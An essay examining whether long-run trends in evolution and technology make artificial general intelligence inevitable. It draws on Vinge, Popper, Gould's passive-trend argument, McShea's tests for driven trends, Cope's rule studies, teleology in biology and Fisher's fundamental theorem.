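# Directional trends in evolution and technology, and whether progress toward general intelligence is inevitable

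## What it means to say that progress is inevitable

The oldest known organisms were single cells, and their descendants include animals with nervous systems and, in a few lineages, large brains. Human tools have developed from chipped stones to computers that write software. Many writers have concluded from one or both of these trends that machines as capable as people must follow. Such machines are usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) uses the term for AI that can match or surpass human intelligence across a range of tasks, though other definitions set a different threshold.

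The argument usually has two steps. The first is that capabilities have risen for a very long time, so they are heading for general intelligence. The second is that because they are heading there, they will reach it. Neither step necessarily follows, since capabilities could keep rising without heading for general intelligence, or head for it and stall on the way. Whether the conclusion holds depends on what "heading for" and "will" mean, and most of the people who shaped the idea used both loosely.

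### From Condorcet to the singularity

In 1793 and 1794, while hiding from arrest during the French Revolution, the mathematician Condorcet wrote a history of the human mind. It ended with a forecast that progress might vary in speed but would never reverse as long as the Earth kept its place in the solar system and no cataclysm took away people's faculties or resources. The English philosopher Herbert Spencer went further in *Social Statics* (1851), calling progress a necessity rather than an accident. He later attributed it to a single law, under which everything from planets to societies changes from uniform to varied.

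In biology, Jean-Baptiste Lamarck proposed in 1809 that living things have a built-in tendency towards greater complexity, which acts in each lineage separately. Wilhelm Haacke coined the term orthogenesis, from the Greek for "straight origin", for this kind of theory in 1893, and Theodor Eimer popularised it five years later. Its supporters held that internal causes drive a lineage in a definite direction and that natural selection can do little to change it. They disagreed about whether this direction had a goal. Carl Nägeli wrote of an inner perfecting principle, while Eimer, a materialist, rejected the idea, and some supporters thought that evolution in a fixed direction could lead a species to extinction. Most biologists abandoned orthogenesis in the twentieth century, once genetics and natural selection together could explain the steady trends that palaeontologists saw in fossils. A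 related but weaker and more local idea survives: some mutations arise more often than others, and this can influence the direction of adaptation.

Samuel Butler applied the question to machines four years after Darwin's *Origin of Species* appeared. In *Darwin Among the Machines* (1863), a playful letter to The Press of Christchurch, New Zealand, signed Cellarius, he compared the lever with the engines of the steamship Great Eastern and asked where such rapid development was leading. He suggested that usefulness to people does for machines what natural selection does for plants and animals. He thought the eventual supremacy of machines was "simply a question of time" and urged his readers to destroy all machines immediately.

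The French Jesuit and palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin combined biological evolution and human history into one story. In *The Phenomenon of Man*, published after his death in 1955, matter gives rise to life, life gives rise to thought, and all minds finally converge at what he called the Omega Point. Fisher and Severini note strong resemblances, and a possible direct link, between Teilhard and the movement that later formed around the "singularity".

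That movement owes its name largely to Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction writer. According to the *Singularity* entry in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, Vinge recalled first using the phrase "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. In January 1983 he wrote in the magazine Omni that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that the world would then pass beyond human understanding. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) estimated a date from the steady improvement of computer hardware. He wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. Others, including the historian Henry Adams in the 1900s and the inventor Ray Kurzweil more recently, reached similar forecasts by extending curves.

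### Trend, direction, target and mechanism

A trend is a sustained change in some statistic of a population, such as its average or its maximum. A direction is the way a process tends to move from its current state. A target is an end state that the process itself represents or favours, and a mechanism is the set of causes behind the movement. All four occur together in deliberate work such as building a bridge, which may be why people so easily confuse them. In simpler systems, some can occur without the others.

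When water runs down a hillside, gravity supplies a mechanism and a direction, which at every point is down the local slope. Neither guarantees that the water will reach the sea. If there is a hollow halfway down, the water stops there and forms a lake. In a weak sense the terrain favours the hollow, since water collects in it from every side, but an observer who accurately measured the first hundred metres of descent and forecast arrival at the coast would be wrong. A direction also need not produce a trend. In a steady stream, every litre moves downhill while the depth measured at the bank stays the same all summer.

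A thermostat has a target, because its setting represents one. It compares the room's temperature with that setting, say 20°C, and turns the heating on when the room is colder. If the room is already at 20°C, the temperature stays constant, so there is a target but no trend. Having a target also does not guarantee reaching it, since a house with a broken boiler can stay cold all winter while the thermostat's setting remains the same.

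Suppose a thousand people start at the same point on a line, and every second each tosses a coin and takes one pace to the right for heads or to the left for tails. The average step is zero wherever a walker stands, yet the crowd spreads out, and its typical distance from the start grows with the square root of the number of tosses. The person furthest to the right will be about 32 paces out after 100 tosses, about 65 after 400 and more than 300 after 10,000. A chart of the leader's position therefore shows a long upward trend, although no walker has a tendency to go right. The most complex organism alive at each date, or the most capable machine, is like the leader of this crowd, so a chart of its progress cannot by itself show whether the whole group tends to move in one direction or is only spreading out.

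So the first step of the inference, from "has risen" to "is heading for", needs evidence about the mechanism behind the trend. Orthogenesis was proposed as that mechanism, but biologists rejected it when they found one that explained the same fossils better, though they still accepted that the trends were real.

### Four things "inevitable" can mean

The second step runs from "heading for" to "will arrive", and here the trouble lies in the word "inevitable". It can make at least four claims about an outcome:

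1. Certain: it will happen.
2. Robust: it would follow from a wide range of different starting points and accidents.
3. Conditionally inevitable: it will happen if certain stated conditions hold.
4. Unpreventable: no person or group has the power to stop it.

Robustness is the least familiar of these and matters most in history and biology. The philosopher Yemima Ben-Menahem (1997), in *Historical contingency*, proposed that an event is more contingent, and so less necessary, the more sensitive it is to initial conditions. Necessity then comes in degrees, which Ben-Menahem (2009), in *Historical Necessity and Contingency*, treated as degrees of stability. Her proposal usefully separates necessity from causation, so an event can have causes and still be contingent. It also allows for tendencies in history without a goal, since many paths can lead to the same outcome even if nothing aims at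 it.

Bouterse (2016), in *Nature and history*, shows why inevitability has little to do with determinism, the view that each state of the world permits only one later state. He imagines two sets of deterministic worlds. In one, histories that begin almost alike drift far apart, while in the other, histories that begin far apart converge. Every event in both sets had to follow from what preceded it, but only in the converging set would a different beginning have led to the same outcome. Histories that involve real chance can also converge. Settling whether the universe is deterministic would therefore not settle whether AGI is inevitable.

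The First World War, which Bouterse uses as an example, shows how the four claims differ. Archduke Franz Ferdinand could have survived the attempt on his life in June 1914. Peace might then have held, in which case the war was fragile, or the alliances and the arms race might have turned some later crisis into much the same war, in which case it was robust. Both possibilities are consistent with the fact that the war happened. To decide between them, a historian has to ask what would have happened otherwise, and Ben-Menahem defends such questions as indispensable in *If Counterfactuals Were Excluded from Historical Reasoning*. The same holds for inventions. If AGI arrives, its arrival will prove that it was possible, but not that it was inevitable.

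The conditional claim that general war was sure to follow if Russia mobilised and Germany kept to its war plan could also have been true by itself, since it leaves open whether either government would do so. Robustness also doesn't settle whether anyone could have prevented the war. An outcome may happen despite almost any accident and still be preventable by people who set out to remove its causes. Conversely, a small accident can start something that nobody can then stop, such as an avalanche.

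How inevitable AGI looks depends on how specifically it is described and on when the question is asked. "A war between European great powers before 1930" survives many more changes to the past than "a war that begins in the summer of 1914", which is why much of Bouterse's argument depends on what counts as a significantly different history. Similarly, it is much easier to defend the claim that some machine will eventually match people across most tasks than a claim about a particular design in a particular decade. An outcome can also begin as one possibility among many and become hard to avoid later. On the contingentist view that Bouterse describes, the science of 2065 was far more settled in 2015 than in 1915, because a century of choices had closed off alternatives.

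Vinge's 1993 paper comes close to making all four claims. He predicts dates with near certainty. He argues for robustness by describing several routes to superhuman intelligence, through computers, networks, links between computers and people, and biology. He treats the number of routes as a reason for confidence. His best-known sentence is conditional: "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will". He also holds that the Singularity cannot be prevented, because automation brings such advantages that a government that forbids it merely lets someone else get there first.

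An argument for one of these claims does little to support the others. Having several routes protects against the failure of one only if the routes fail independently, and Vinge wrote that all but the biological route depend largely on the same hardware trend. Competition may explain why a ban would fail, but it gives no reason to think that the machine can be built. Vinge also wrote that people set the initial conditions and could make the change less harmful even if they could not stop it.

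Most careful defenders now keep to the conditional claim. Fisher and Severini cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2009 named two conditions for a transformed, "posthuman" future. Present trends in technology must continue, and superintelligence must be technically feasible. He thought both conditions were likely but not guaranteed. Conditional claims are easier to defend, but they can be trivially true. The claim that AGI will come if researchers carry on until they succeed, for example, would hold for anything possible. Bouterse's example from physics has a milder form of this problem. Someone who thinks the concept of the quark was inevitable holds that physicists in nearly every world with quarks and modern physics would eventually arrive at it. A sceptic will ask how much of that inevitability comes from assuming modern physics in the first place.

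### Popper on laws and trends

Karl Popper, the Austrian-born philosopher of science, was also interested in the conditions. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) he attacked the belief that history follows laws of development that let us forecast its course. A scientific law states what happens whenever certain conditions hold, whereas a trend is a fact about one stretch of history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* entry quotes him naming technical progress among the trends that people mistook for laws.

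Popper's own example, which Farnam Street's *The Central Mistake of Historicism* reproduces, is a thread that can bear one pound and breaks when someone hangs two pounds on it. Explaining the break requires a law about such threads and the particular facts that this is such a thread and that someone hung this weight on it. Without the weight, the law would still be true, but the thread would not break. A trend likewise always depends on particular facts. Marx saw a trend towards the accumulation of means of production; Popper replied that it would be unlikely to persist in a rapidly shrinking population. He thought the central mistake of historicism was to believe in "absolute trends", which continue whatever happens around them. Astronomers can forecast eclipses centuries ahead only because the solar system, unlike society, is isolated and repeats itself.

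Popper advised trying to imagine the conditions under which a favourite trend would disappear. Vinge did some of this. He wrote that if single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, the computers of the early 1990s might fall short of the brain by a factor of ten billion. Hardware progress could then level off early in the new century, because engineers would be unable to automate the design of ever more complex machines. In 2007 he gave a talk titled "What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?", which appears in Vinge's *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. In 1993 he was much less willing to imagine an end to competition between states and firms, though the trend also depends on that competition, which could change.

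Trends can still be useful for forecasting. Popper accepted that some trends have explanations, and someone who knows the explanation can say what will happen while the conditions last. But as Jordan (1963) argued in *Philosophy and Ideology*, nobody can be sure of having found all the conditions, so nobody knows how long the trend will last, which is a reason for wide margins of error. Popper's stronger claim, that no laws of historical development exist, is also open to dispute. The philosopher Richard Hudelson objected in 1980 that Popper never showed such laws to be impossible or unknowable. Still, anyone who claims that a trend is certain to continue needs either such a law or a reason to expect the conditions to last.

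Popper also argued that new knowledge, including inventions, changes the course of history, and that nobody can predict now what people will only come to know later, because they would then know it already. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* entry presents this as a short logical proof that forecasting history is impossible, but one can still expect a problem to be solved without knowing the solution, just as a government can predict that next year's census will establish the size of the population without knowing the figure. Vinge held this kind of expectation in 1983. Fisher and Severini report that he was more certain that the singularity would come than of the technical process that would bring it about. The census is predictable because a population certainly has a size and the government has a reliable way to count it. A forecast of AGI needs comparable grounds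 for thinking that a solution exists and that people will search in a way that finds it.

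## How a trend can arise with nothing driving it

The best-known trend in the history of life runs from bacteria to large and complicated animals. In *Full House* (1996), the American palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that this trend could have arisen without any tendency towards complexity. Life began close to the simplest form that can live, a limit Gould called the left wall. Some lineages later became more complex and others simpler, but there was little room to become simpler. As species multiplied, they spread towards greater complexity, and the complexity of the most complex species increased. Gould compared the process to a drunk staggering between the wall of a bar and a gutter, who ends up in the gutter without aiming for it.

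Most life stayed near the wall of minimum complexity. Gould points out, in a passage transcribed in prof-pangaea's blog post *Progress vs. Variation Part II*, that bacteria had the Earth to themselves for more than half of life's history. In his view, they are still the most common form of life and as simple as ever. He accepted that average complexity may have risen, but denied that this shows any general push towards greater complexity.

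### A random walk with a wall

Adding a wall to the previous section's coin-tossing crowd gives Gould's model. Suppose 1,000 walkers start against a wall at zero. Each takes 10,000 steps of one pace, outwards or inwards with equal chance, and stays put if a step would cross the wall. At the end, the average walker is about 80 paces out and the furthest is typically about 340, but the most common positions are still right beside the wall.

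Now suppose the coin is slightly biased, so that 51 steps in every 100 go outwards. The table shows typical results for both coins.

| 1,000 walkers after 10,000 steps | Fair coin | 51% outwards |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the wall | 80 | 225 |
| Furthest walker | 340 | 530 |
| Commonest distance | near 0 | about 220 |
| Number within ten paces of the wall | 80 | 2 |
| Nearest walker | at the wall | about 4 |

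Over the first 100 steps, the bias moves a walker outwards by only two paces, while luck typically moves it about ten paces either way. But the effect of the bias grows in proportion to time, while the effect of luck grows only with the square root of time. The two are equal after 2,500 steps, and by 10,000 almost no walkers are left near the wall. The record distance rises with either coin, but the most common distance moves away from the wall only with the biased one.

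Gould popularised this argument but did not invent it. John Maynard Smith had discussed the simplest possible organism as a lower limit in 1970, and Steven Stanley gave a similar explanation for increases in body size in 1973. A forum post, *Beware of Stephen J. Gould*, accuses Gould of misrepresenting his fellow biologists as naive believers in progress. The record is mixed, since the palaeobiologist McShea (1996) lists Darwin, Julian Huxley and many later evolutionists in *Metazoan Complexity and Evolution* as thinking that complexity generally rises, but also lists sceptics going back to George Williams in 1966.

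Another critique, *The “Drunkard’s Walk” Theory of Complexity*, argues that Gould ignores the functional improvements that came with complexity. These improvements are real, but they don't refute him. Selection could favour more complexity in half of all lineages and less in the other half, and the overall pattern would look like unbiased chance. To tell whether selection favours complexity overall, biologists have to measure the balance across all lineages.

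### Three tests and what they miss

McShea calls a trend passive if increases and decreases are equally common and a boundary makes the spread lopsided, and driven if increases outnumber decreases across the group. A passive trend still has causes, but they don't push most lineages in the same direction. Natural selection may enlarge one species while shrinking another, and it may also maintain the boundary by eliminating anything that falls below it.

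The leading lineage is more likely to rise than to fall in a driven trend, but equally likely to do either in a passive one. In a passive trend, the highest level reached increases only because some lineage happens to have a run of increases. McShea pointed out in 1994 that if the primate trend towards intelligence is passive, a species as intelligent as ours has no particular tendency to become more so.

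In McShea's simplest test, a trend is probably driven if the least complex members of a growing group become more complex. If this minimum doesn't change, the result is much less informative, because a few members can remain simple even under a weak drive. In the table, the biased coin moves the average to 225, yet the nearest walker is still about four paces from the wall. A rising minimum is also ambiguous in a shrinking group, because extinction may have removed the simplest members.

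A more direct test compares ancestors with their descendants and counts how often the value rose or fell. It requires a reliable family tree, and the comparisons have to start well away from the wall, because an ancestor at the wall can only have descendants further out. A caption in *Evolutionary Trends* gives the example of an ancestor of very low complexity, whose descendants would probably be more complex whether or not the trend was driven. For this reason, *Driven progressive evolution of genome sequence complexity in Cyanobacteria*, which reports a driven trend, follows McShea's advice to use only pairs in which both members are above average. Small samples can also hide a weak bias. It would take about 10,000 single-step comparisons to distinguish a coin that lands heads 51% of the time from a fair one with reasonable confidence.

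The last test is for skew, a long tail on one side of a distribution. A wall gives the whole group a long tail on the complex side. A subgroup far from the wall should spread evenly in both directions, unless the same drive also acts on it. *Quantifying Passive and Driven Large-Scale Evolutionary Trends* (Wang 2001) turned this idea into a calculation that divides a trend into passive and driven portions. But a steady bias can move a whole subgroup away from the wall without skewing it, and the skews of different subgroups can cancel out.

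Whether a trend is driven can also depend on the scale. As another caption in *Evolutionary Trends* shows, a trend may be driven across a large group while each lineage within it only spreads out. A large group can also have no overall drive even though the lineages within it are strongly driven, if they are driven in opposite directions.

### Body size

Biologists have tested these ideas most thoroughly on Cope's rule, the claim that animal lineages tend to evolve larger bodies. The rule is named after the nineteenth-century American palaeontologist Edward Drinker Cope.

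The clearest evidence of a drive comes from North American mammals. In *Cope's Rule and the Dynamics of Body Mass Evolution* (1998), Alroy estimated the body mass of 1,534 fossil species, mostly from the size of a lower molar. He could match 779 of them with an older species of the same genus, which he used as a stand-in for the ancestor. The younger species was larger in 56.7% of pairs and was 9.1% heavier on average. That bias is large enough to account for the gradual rise in average mass over the past 66 million years. Many of the stand-ins were surely not ancestors, but Alroy argued that these errors would hide a bias rather than create one.

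The smallest mammals, however, stayed about the same size, because the bias was close to zero among small species. The test of the minimum would therefore have missed this drive. The bias also does not explain the largest jump in the record, when average mass rose from about 150 grams in the last million years of the Cretaceous to about one kilogram in the first million years after the mass extinction. Alroy suggested that the loss of the dinosaurs and other large land animals had made room for larger mammals.

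Random change does not appear to explain the trend toward larger bodies in marine animals. Heim, Knope and colleagues (2015), in *Cope’s Rule In The Evolution Of Marine Animals*, compiled the body sizes of 17,208 genera from the past 542 million years. These are nearly three-quarters of the marine genera in the fossil record, according to Stanford News' *Animals tend to evolve toward larger sizes over time, Stanford study finds* (2015). Mean volume rose 150-fold and the maximum more than 100,000-fold, while the minimum fell by a factor of less than ten. The team simulated evolution from small ancestors in two ways, with neutral drift, where size changes at random, and with an advantage for larger bodies. Neutral drift could not reproduce the increases in the mean and the maximum.

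Most of the increase occurred because classes whose animals were already large early on later split into more genera than classes of small animals did. This raises the average even when descendants are no larger than their ancestors, so the trend was not driven in McShea's sense either. *Approaches to Macroevolution* counts this kind of sorting between groups as an "active" trend, but notes that McShea's "driven" category excludes it.

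Czekanski‐Moir and Rundell (2020), in *Endless forms most stupid, icky, and small*, object that the marine data omit many of the tiniest animals, such as those that live between grains of sand and rarely leave fossils. Heim's neutral model predicted that the smallest animals alive today could have a volume of about a millionth of a cubic millimetre. The smallest known gastrotrich, a microscopic worm-like animal, is close to that, at about seven millionths. The omission weakens any argument based on the minimum size and may also distort the average. It affects the evidence from the maximum less, because adding tiny animals would not change the size of the largest ones.

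In other groups the evidence conflicts:

- *Turtle body size evolution is determined by lineage‐specific specializations* (2023) found no directional trend in turtles, and describes such trends as rare among vertebrates apart from mammals and pterosaurs.
- *Body Size Reductions in Nonmammalian Eutheriodont Therapsids* counted nine increases and 25 decreases in skull length among the therocephalians, extinct relatives of mammals.
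- *No evidence for Peto’s paradox in terrestrial vertebrates* (2025) reports evidence for Cope's rule in all four vertebrate classes that it examined.
- *Cephalopod body size and macroecology through deep time* (2025) reports that two of four cephalopod groups follow the rule. It used the largest specimens from each period, though, so it measured a trend in the maximum.

Ecology may explain some of the disagreement. *Ecological determinants of Cope's rule and its inverse* (Roy, Brännström and Dieckmann, 2024) models species that eat one another, compete, split and die out. When interactions depended only on relative size and extinction was unlikely, species evolved larger bodies until the community stabilised. When the risk of extinction was higher, the largest predators repeatedly died out and smaller species evolved larger bodies to replace them. Strong direct competition could reverse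 this cycle, so that species evolved smaller bodies. The model therefore contains a real drive towards larger size, but that drive depends on ecological conditions that can change.

### Complexity and brain size

Complexity is harder to measure than size. McShea defines it as the number of different kinds of parts, or of interactions between them, regardless of their function. He separates it into four types, depending on whether a biologist counts physical parts or developmental interactions, and whether these are nested in levels. One animal can be more complex than another in one type and less complex in a different type, so he doubts that animals can be usefully ranked by overall complexity.

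McShea reviewed the fossil evidence in 1996 and found good evidence of only one trend across all animals, an early rise in the number of cell types. Even that count was suspect, because biologists have studied vertebrate cells far more closely than those of other animals. Studies of particular groups gave mixed results. Aquatic arthropods evolved more kinds of legs over roughly the first half of their history and then levelled off. The minimum number of kinds also rose for a while, which suggests a drive. Backbones also became more varied between fish and mammals, but when McShea compared ancestors with their descendants, he found no bias toward greater variety. He concluded that the evidence justified only "an emphatic agnosticism".

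Later work has found a partly driven trend. Li, Brinkworth and colleagues (2023), in *Divergent vertebral formulae shape the evolution of axial complexity in mammals*, measured how many vertebrae 1,136 living mammal species have and how evenly these are divided among the regions of the spine. Increases significantly outnumbered decreases in their reconstructed family tree. But using Wang's method, they attributed only between a quarter and a third of the skew to patterns within groups, so they judged the trend mainly passive, with a driven component. They also had to estimate the ancestral values from living species, and such estimates can be badly wrong when there is a trend. The only earlier broad study they cite as finding a driven trend concerned the limbs of crustaceans.

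Large animals generally have large brains, so brain size has to be compared with body size. In *Brawn before brains in placental mammals after the end-Cretaceous extinction* (2022), Ornella Bertrand and colleagues used scans of fossil skulls to show that relative brain size fell at first after the dinosaurs died out, because bodies grew faster than brains, and rose only later, in some groups. In *Co-evolutionary dynamics of mammalian brain and body size* (2024), Chris Venditti, Joanna Baker and Robert Barton compared about 1,500 mammal species and found that relative brain size tended to rise over time in primates, rodents and carnivores, but not across mammals as a whole.

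So relative brain size looks driven in some branches of mammals, including ours, but not in animals generally. Czekanski-Moir and Rundell give many examples of shrinking nervous systems. Tapeworms usually have about 400 neurons or fewer, whereas their free-living relatives have at least 8,000. Barnacles have brains of fewer than 200 neurons, and bivalves such as clams no longer have heads. These animals are successful, but a chart of the largest brain at each date would leave them out.

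### Two proposed general tendencies

McShea later argued that complexity has a built-in tendency to rise after all. In *Biology's First Law* (2010), he and the philosopher Robert Brandon proposed the zero-force evolutionary law, which holds that wherever there is variation and heredity, diversity and complexity will increase on average unless selection or some constraint prevents it. In their example, the pickets of a new fence start out identical but gradually become different as each gets its own knocks and stains. Repeated body parts such as vertebrae or legs should likewise become less alike if nothing keeps them the same. Unlike Gould's trend, this one doesn't require a wall, and it should appear in every lineage.

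The law has some experimental support. In 2013, Leonore Fleming and McShea compared normal fruit flies with laboratory mutants, on which selection acts only weakly, and found that the mutants were more complex on average. In *Puzzles for ZFEL* (2012), Martin Barrett and colleagues objected that diversity and complexity do not change at all when no evolutionary causes are acting. They count the random changes that make parts diverge as causes, so in their view the law does not describe a state free of forces.

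The larger difficulty in applying the law to intelligence is its definition of complexity. A wrecked car is as complex as a working one under McShea's definition, so a tendency towards more varied parts need not produce anything useful, let alone a brain.

Michael Wong, Robert Hazen and colleagues proposed a law about function instead, in *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems* (2023). A system's functional information is −log₂ F, where F is the fraction of all possible arrangements of its parts that perform a chosen function at least as well as its own arrangement does. If one arrangement in 1,024 does as well, the system has 10 bits, and if only one in about a million does, it has 20. Under their law of increasing functional information, this number will rise if many different arrangements undergo selection for one or more functions. They apply the law to minerals and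 stars as well as to living things, and count mere persistence as a function.

The biologist Meredith Root-Bernstein replied in a 2024 letter that evolution is not driven by or towards increasing information and complexity. The increase is also hard to measure, because nobody can list all the possible arrangements of a cell, let alone test them. The law is close to true by definition, because selection for a function means keeping the arrangements that perform it better. If the set of arrangements is fixed, the increase must also stop once the best one has been found.

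The result also depends on the function chosen. Tapeworms have evolved a specialised head that grips the host's intestine, while losing their own gut and most of their nervous system. Their functional information has presumably risen if the function is living in an intestine, and fallen if it is finding food in open water. So even if the law is correct, it does not imply that selection will generally favour intelligence.

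### Records in technology

Most of the well-known trends in technology are trends in a maximum, such as the height of the tallest building, the speed of the fastest computer, the highest score on a test, or the number of transistors on a leading chip (Moore's law). Undirected spread can produce rising records here too. Technology also began with simple things, and many are still in use. People still buy hammers, and manufacturers still sell huge numbers of 8-bit microcontrollers, a simple kind of chip that dates from the 1970s.

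Even a long list of top performers can be a poor guide to the rest. The TOP500 project has ranked the world's 500 fastest computers twice a year since 1993, and the machine in last place has become enormously faster. But the 500th-fastest computer in the world is still near the top of the range, so we can infer little about ordinary computers from its progress.

The shape of a record's rise gives some evidence of whether something is driving it, but only if we also know how many attempts there were. With a fair coin and a fixed number of walkers, quadrupling the time only doubles the record. If each step is a percentage change in performance, a record that grows by the same percentage every year for decades rises much faster than that, which suggests a drive if the number of walkers is fixed. In practice, it seldom is. If the lineages keep branching, so that their number also grows by a steady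 percentage, the record can rise just as steadily with a fair coin, because more and more walkers have the chance of a lucky run.

Engineers, unlike natural selection, can aim at a result, so a drive is more plausible in technology than in biology. But engineers do not all aim at the same result. One company may make a faster chip while another gives up speed for a lower price or longer battery life, and both would call their product an improvement. Researchers would still have to count the changes to find out whether most go the same way on a particular measure.

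The most useful data would be a census of everything on sale each year, including the cheapest and least capable products. If the median and minimum capability both rise, spread alone is an unlikely explanation. Researchers could then compare each product with its predecessor from the same maker, at a similar price and for the same use, and count how often capability rose or fell. This is easier to do with technology than with fossils because companies usually record which product replaced which. The census should also record which products disappeared because, as with Heim's marine animals, the average can rise when weaker product lines die out, even if new versions are no better than old ones.

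For AI, this would mean testing small and cheap models as well as the leading ones, and comparing each with an earlier model of similar cost. Abandoned training runs and models that companies never release would be hard to include. Leaving them out could make progress look more consistent than it was, because a company that trains a disappointing successor can keep selling the old model.

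## Whether natural selection has a goal

North American mammals have tended to be larger than their ancestors, and selection may well have caused this. It does not follow that they were heading for any particular size. Most biologists hold that natural selection has no goal, and their view leads to a well-known objection to the idea that evolution was bound to produce intelligence:

1. Natural selection acts only on present differences in survival and reproduction.
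2. A future state cannot affect present survival and reproduction.
3. So no future state is the target of natural selection.
4. So past evolutionary change gives no reason to expect that evolution will arrive at any particular end.

Natural selection depends on present differences almost by definition, since it happens when heritable differences lead some organisms to leave more descendants than others. This is true even of behavior whose benefit comes later. Squirrels bury nuts in autumn because ancestors that did so survived earlier winters more often. If winters became mild next year, squirrels would still bury nuts.

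Somebody's idea of a future state can affect the present, so the claim about future states needs a qualification. A breeder who wants smaller dogs can choose parents today with the puppies of ten generations later in mind. Nothing in nature selects parents this way. The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr (1983) discussed the first clam to fuse the edges of its mantle, the tissue that lines the shell. The change may have helped that clam in its own surroundings, and it also made it possible for clams to diversify much later. Mayr held that this later success has no bearing on whether the fused mantle was an adaptation, which depends only on selection that has already happened.

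Whether natural selection has a target depends on what counts as one. Nothing in natural selection represents an end state the way a thermostat's setting does. But selection can have a target in the weaker sense that it pushes a population toward a particular state. If dark moths always survive better than light ones, selection favours a population made up entirely of dark moths. How long this lasts depends on the surroundings.

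### Purpose without foresight

Biologists still say that hearts are for pumping blood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996, revised 2026) lists several reasons to distrust such language, including the worry that it explains a present trait by its future results. In 1958 the biologist Colin Pittendrigh coined "teleonomic" to describe living systems that behave in a goal-directed way, and hoped the term would free biology from this problem.

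Mayr gave the word "teleonomic" a more exact meaning. Okasha (2022) explains in *Goal Attributions in Biology* that a teleonomic process in Mayr's sense has an endpoint and follows a program that evolved beforehand. For example, a salmon swims to the stream where it hatched and stops when it gets there. The program that guides it, which learning can modify, exists before the journey starts, so the cause comes before the effect. A falling rock also reaches an end state, but only through physical law, and Mayr called such processes teleomatic.

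On this account, organisms can have goals even though the process that produced them has none. A fish's genes guide its development but contain no plan for descendants with legs. *Teleological and Teleonomic* (MacNeill, 2006) summarizes Mayr's 1974 essay on the subject. MacNeill agrees with nearly all of the essay but would say only that there is no observable evidence of a goal in evolution.

The philosopher Ernest Nagel objected that a knee reflex follows a program without being goal-directed. He instead required that a goal-directed system be able to reach the same end by different routes and correct for disturbances on the way. The human body does this when it regulates the water content of the blood. Evolution doesn't pass this test either, since no known mechanism detects when a lineage strays from a long-term course and steers it back.

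Philosophers such as Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander explain function by past selection. The heart's function is to pump blood because earlier hearts did so, which helped their owners survive and reproduce. This account separates functions from lucky side effects, such as the nose's ability to hold up glasses. It also explains why a heart that cannot pump is defective, and it refers only to past causes. A trait's function can change over time. Feathers, for example, may have spread first because they attracted mates, later because they kept animals warm, and only after that because they helped in flight.

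### A program with a built-in target

In *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), the biologist Richard Dawkins described a computer program that starts with a random string of 28 letters and spaces. It copies the string many times with occasional errors, keeps the copy that most resembles the line "Methinks it is like a weasel" from *Hamlet*, and repeats the process. One run reached the line in 43 generations. Typing 28 characters at random would produce it about once in 10⁴⁰ attempts. Dawkins wanted to show how much faster selection is than pure chance when it can build on small improvements.

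The program has a target, however, because Dawkins typed the line into it. He warned that this made it misleading as a model of evolution, which has no distant target. The program selects a string with ten correct letters over one with nine, although both are gibberish. In nature, selection favours an intermediate form only if it already helps its owner survive or reproduce. The target line also stays the same throughout the run, while the conditions organisms face keep changing.

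A more realistic program would score each copy by what it can do. Dawkins later described programs of this kind, which evolve simulated spider webs and score them by how many flies they catch. The programmer doesn't specify the winning design in advance but still chooses how to score the webs, as in machine learning.

### What selection increases

The nearest thing to a score in natural selection is fitness, which in its simplest form is the average number of surviving offspring that an organism leaves. Suppose that organisms reproduce asexually, each type has a constant fitness, and there are no mutations or chance events. In each generation, a type's share of the population is multiplied by its fitness and divided by the mean fitness. The new mean is therefore the average of the squared fitnesses divided by the old mean. Subtracting the old mean gives a simple formula, which Ahmed, Goodgold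 and Kothari (2025), in *Cumulants, Moments and Selection*, derive:

rise in mean fitness = variance in fitness ÷ mean fitness

If half the population has a fitness of 1.0 and half has 1.1, the mean is 1.05. Everyone is 0.05 away from the mean, so the variance is 0.05², or 0.0025. The rise in mean fitness over one generation is the variance divided by the mean, 0.0025 ÷ 1.05, or about 0.0024. In the next generation, the fitter type makes up 52.4% of the population and the mean is 1.0524.

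A variance cannot be negative, so under these conditions selection never lowers mean fitness. But selection uses up the variation it depends on. After 50 generations, the fitter type makes up more than 99% of the population, and mean fitness rises by less than 0.0001 per generation. Mean fitness cannot exceed 1.1 unless a fitter type appears.

Harmful mutations can stop mean fitness from rising before it reaches its maximum. Ahmed and colleagues simulated a population in which each individual had a 20% chance of a harmful mutation, a rate based on influenza. The maximum fitness was 1, but mean fitness settled around 0.8, even though selection removed less fit individuals in every generation.

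In 1930 the geneticist and statistician Ronald Fisher published a more general result, which he called the fundamental theorem of natural selection. According to the theorem, selection increases fitness at a rate equal to the genetic variance in fitness. The variance is not divided by mean fitness because Fisher measured fitness as a continuous rate of growth. Under sexual reproduction, "genetic variance" covers only the part that comes from adding up the average effects of individual genes.

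For about 40 years nearly everyone took the theorem to describe the total change in a population's mean fitness, and critics found many cases in which the mean fell. In 1972 George Price showed that Fisher had meant only part of the change. Frank (2011), in *Wright's adaptive landscape versus Fisher's fundamental theorem*, writes the total as a sum:

total change = change due to selection + change due to the environment

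The selection term shows what would happen if conditions stayed the same. The environment term covers everything else, including the weather, competitors and changes in the population's mix of genes. According to *A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection*, mathematical geneticists now generally accept that Fisher's theorem is true, but many doubt its biological importance because it leaves out the environment term.

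In the example above, suppose a hard winter reduces both types' fitness by 1%. Selection still raises mean fitness by 0.0024, but the winter lowers it by 0.0105, so it falls from 1.05 to about 1.042 even though the fitter type has become more common.

Fisher expected gains and losses in mean fitness to roughly cancel over time. A population with a mean fitness of 1.1 would grow almost 14,000-fold in 100 generations, so crowding must eventually bring the mean back to about 1. *Host–parasite coevolution* notes that he also thought the evolution of other species probably mattered more than changes in climate. For example, when a host evolves a better defence, its parasites' environment gets worse.

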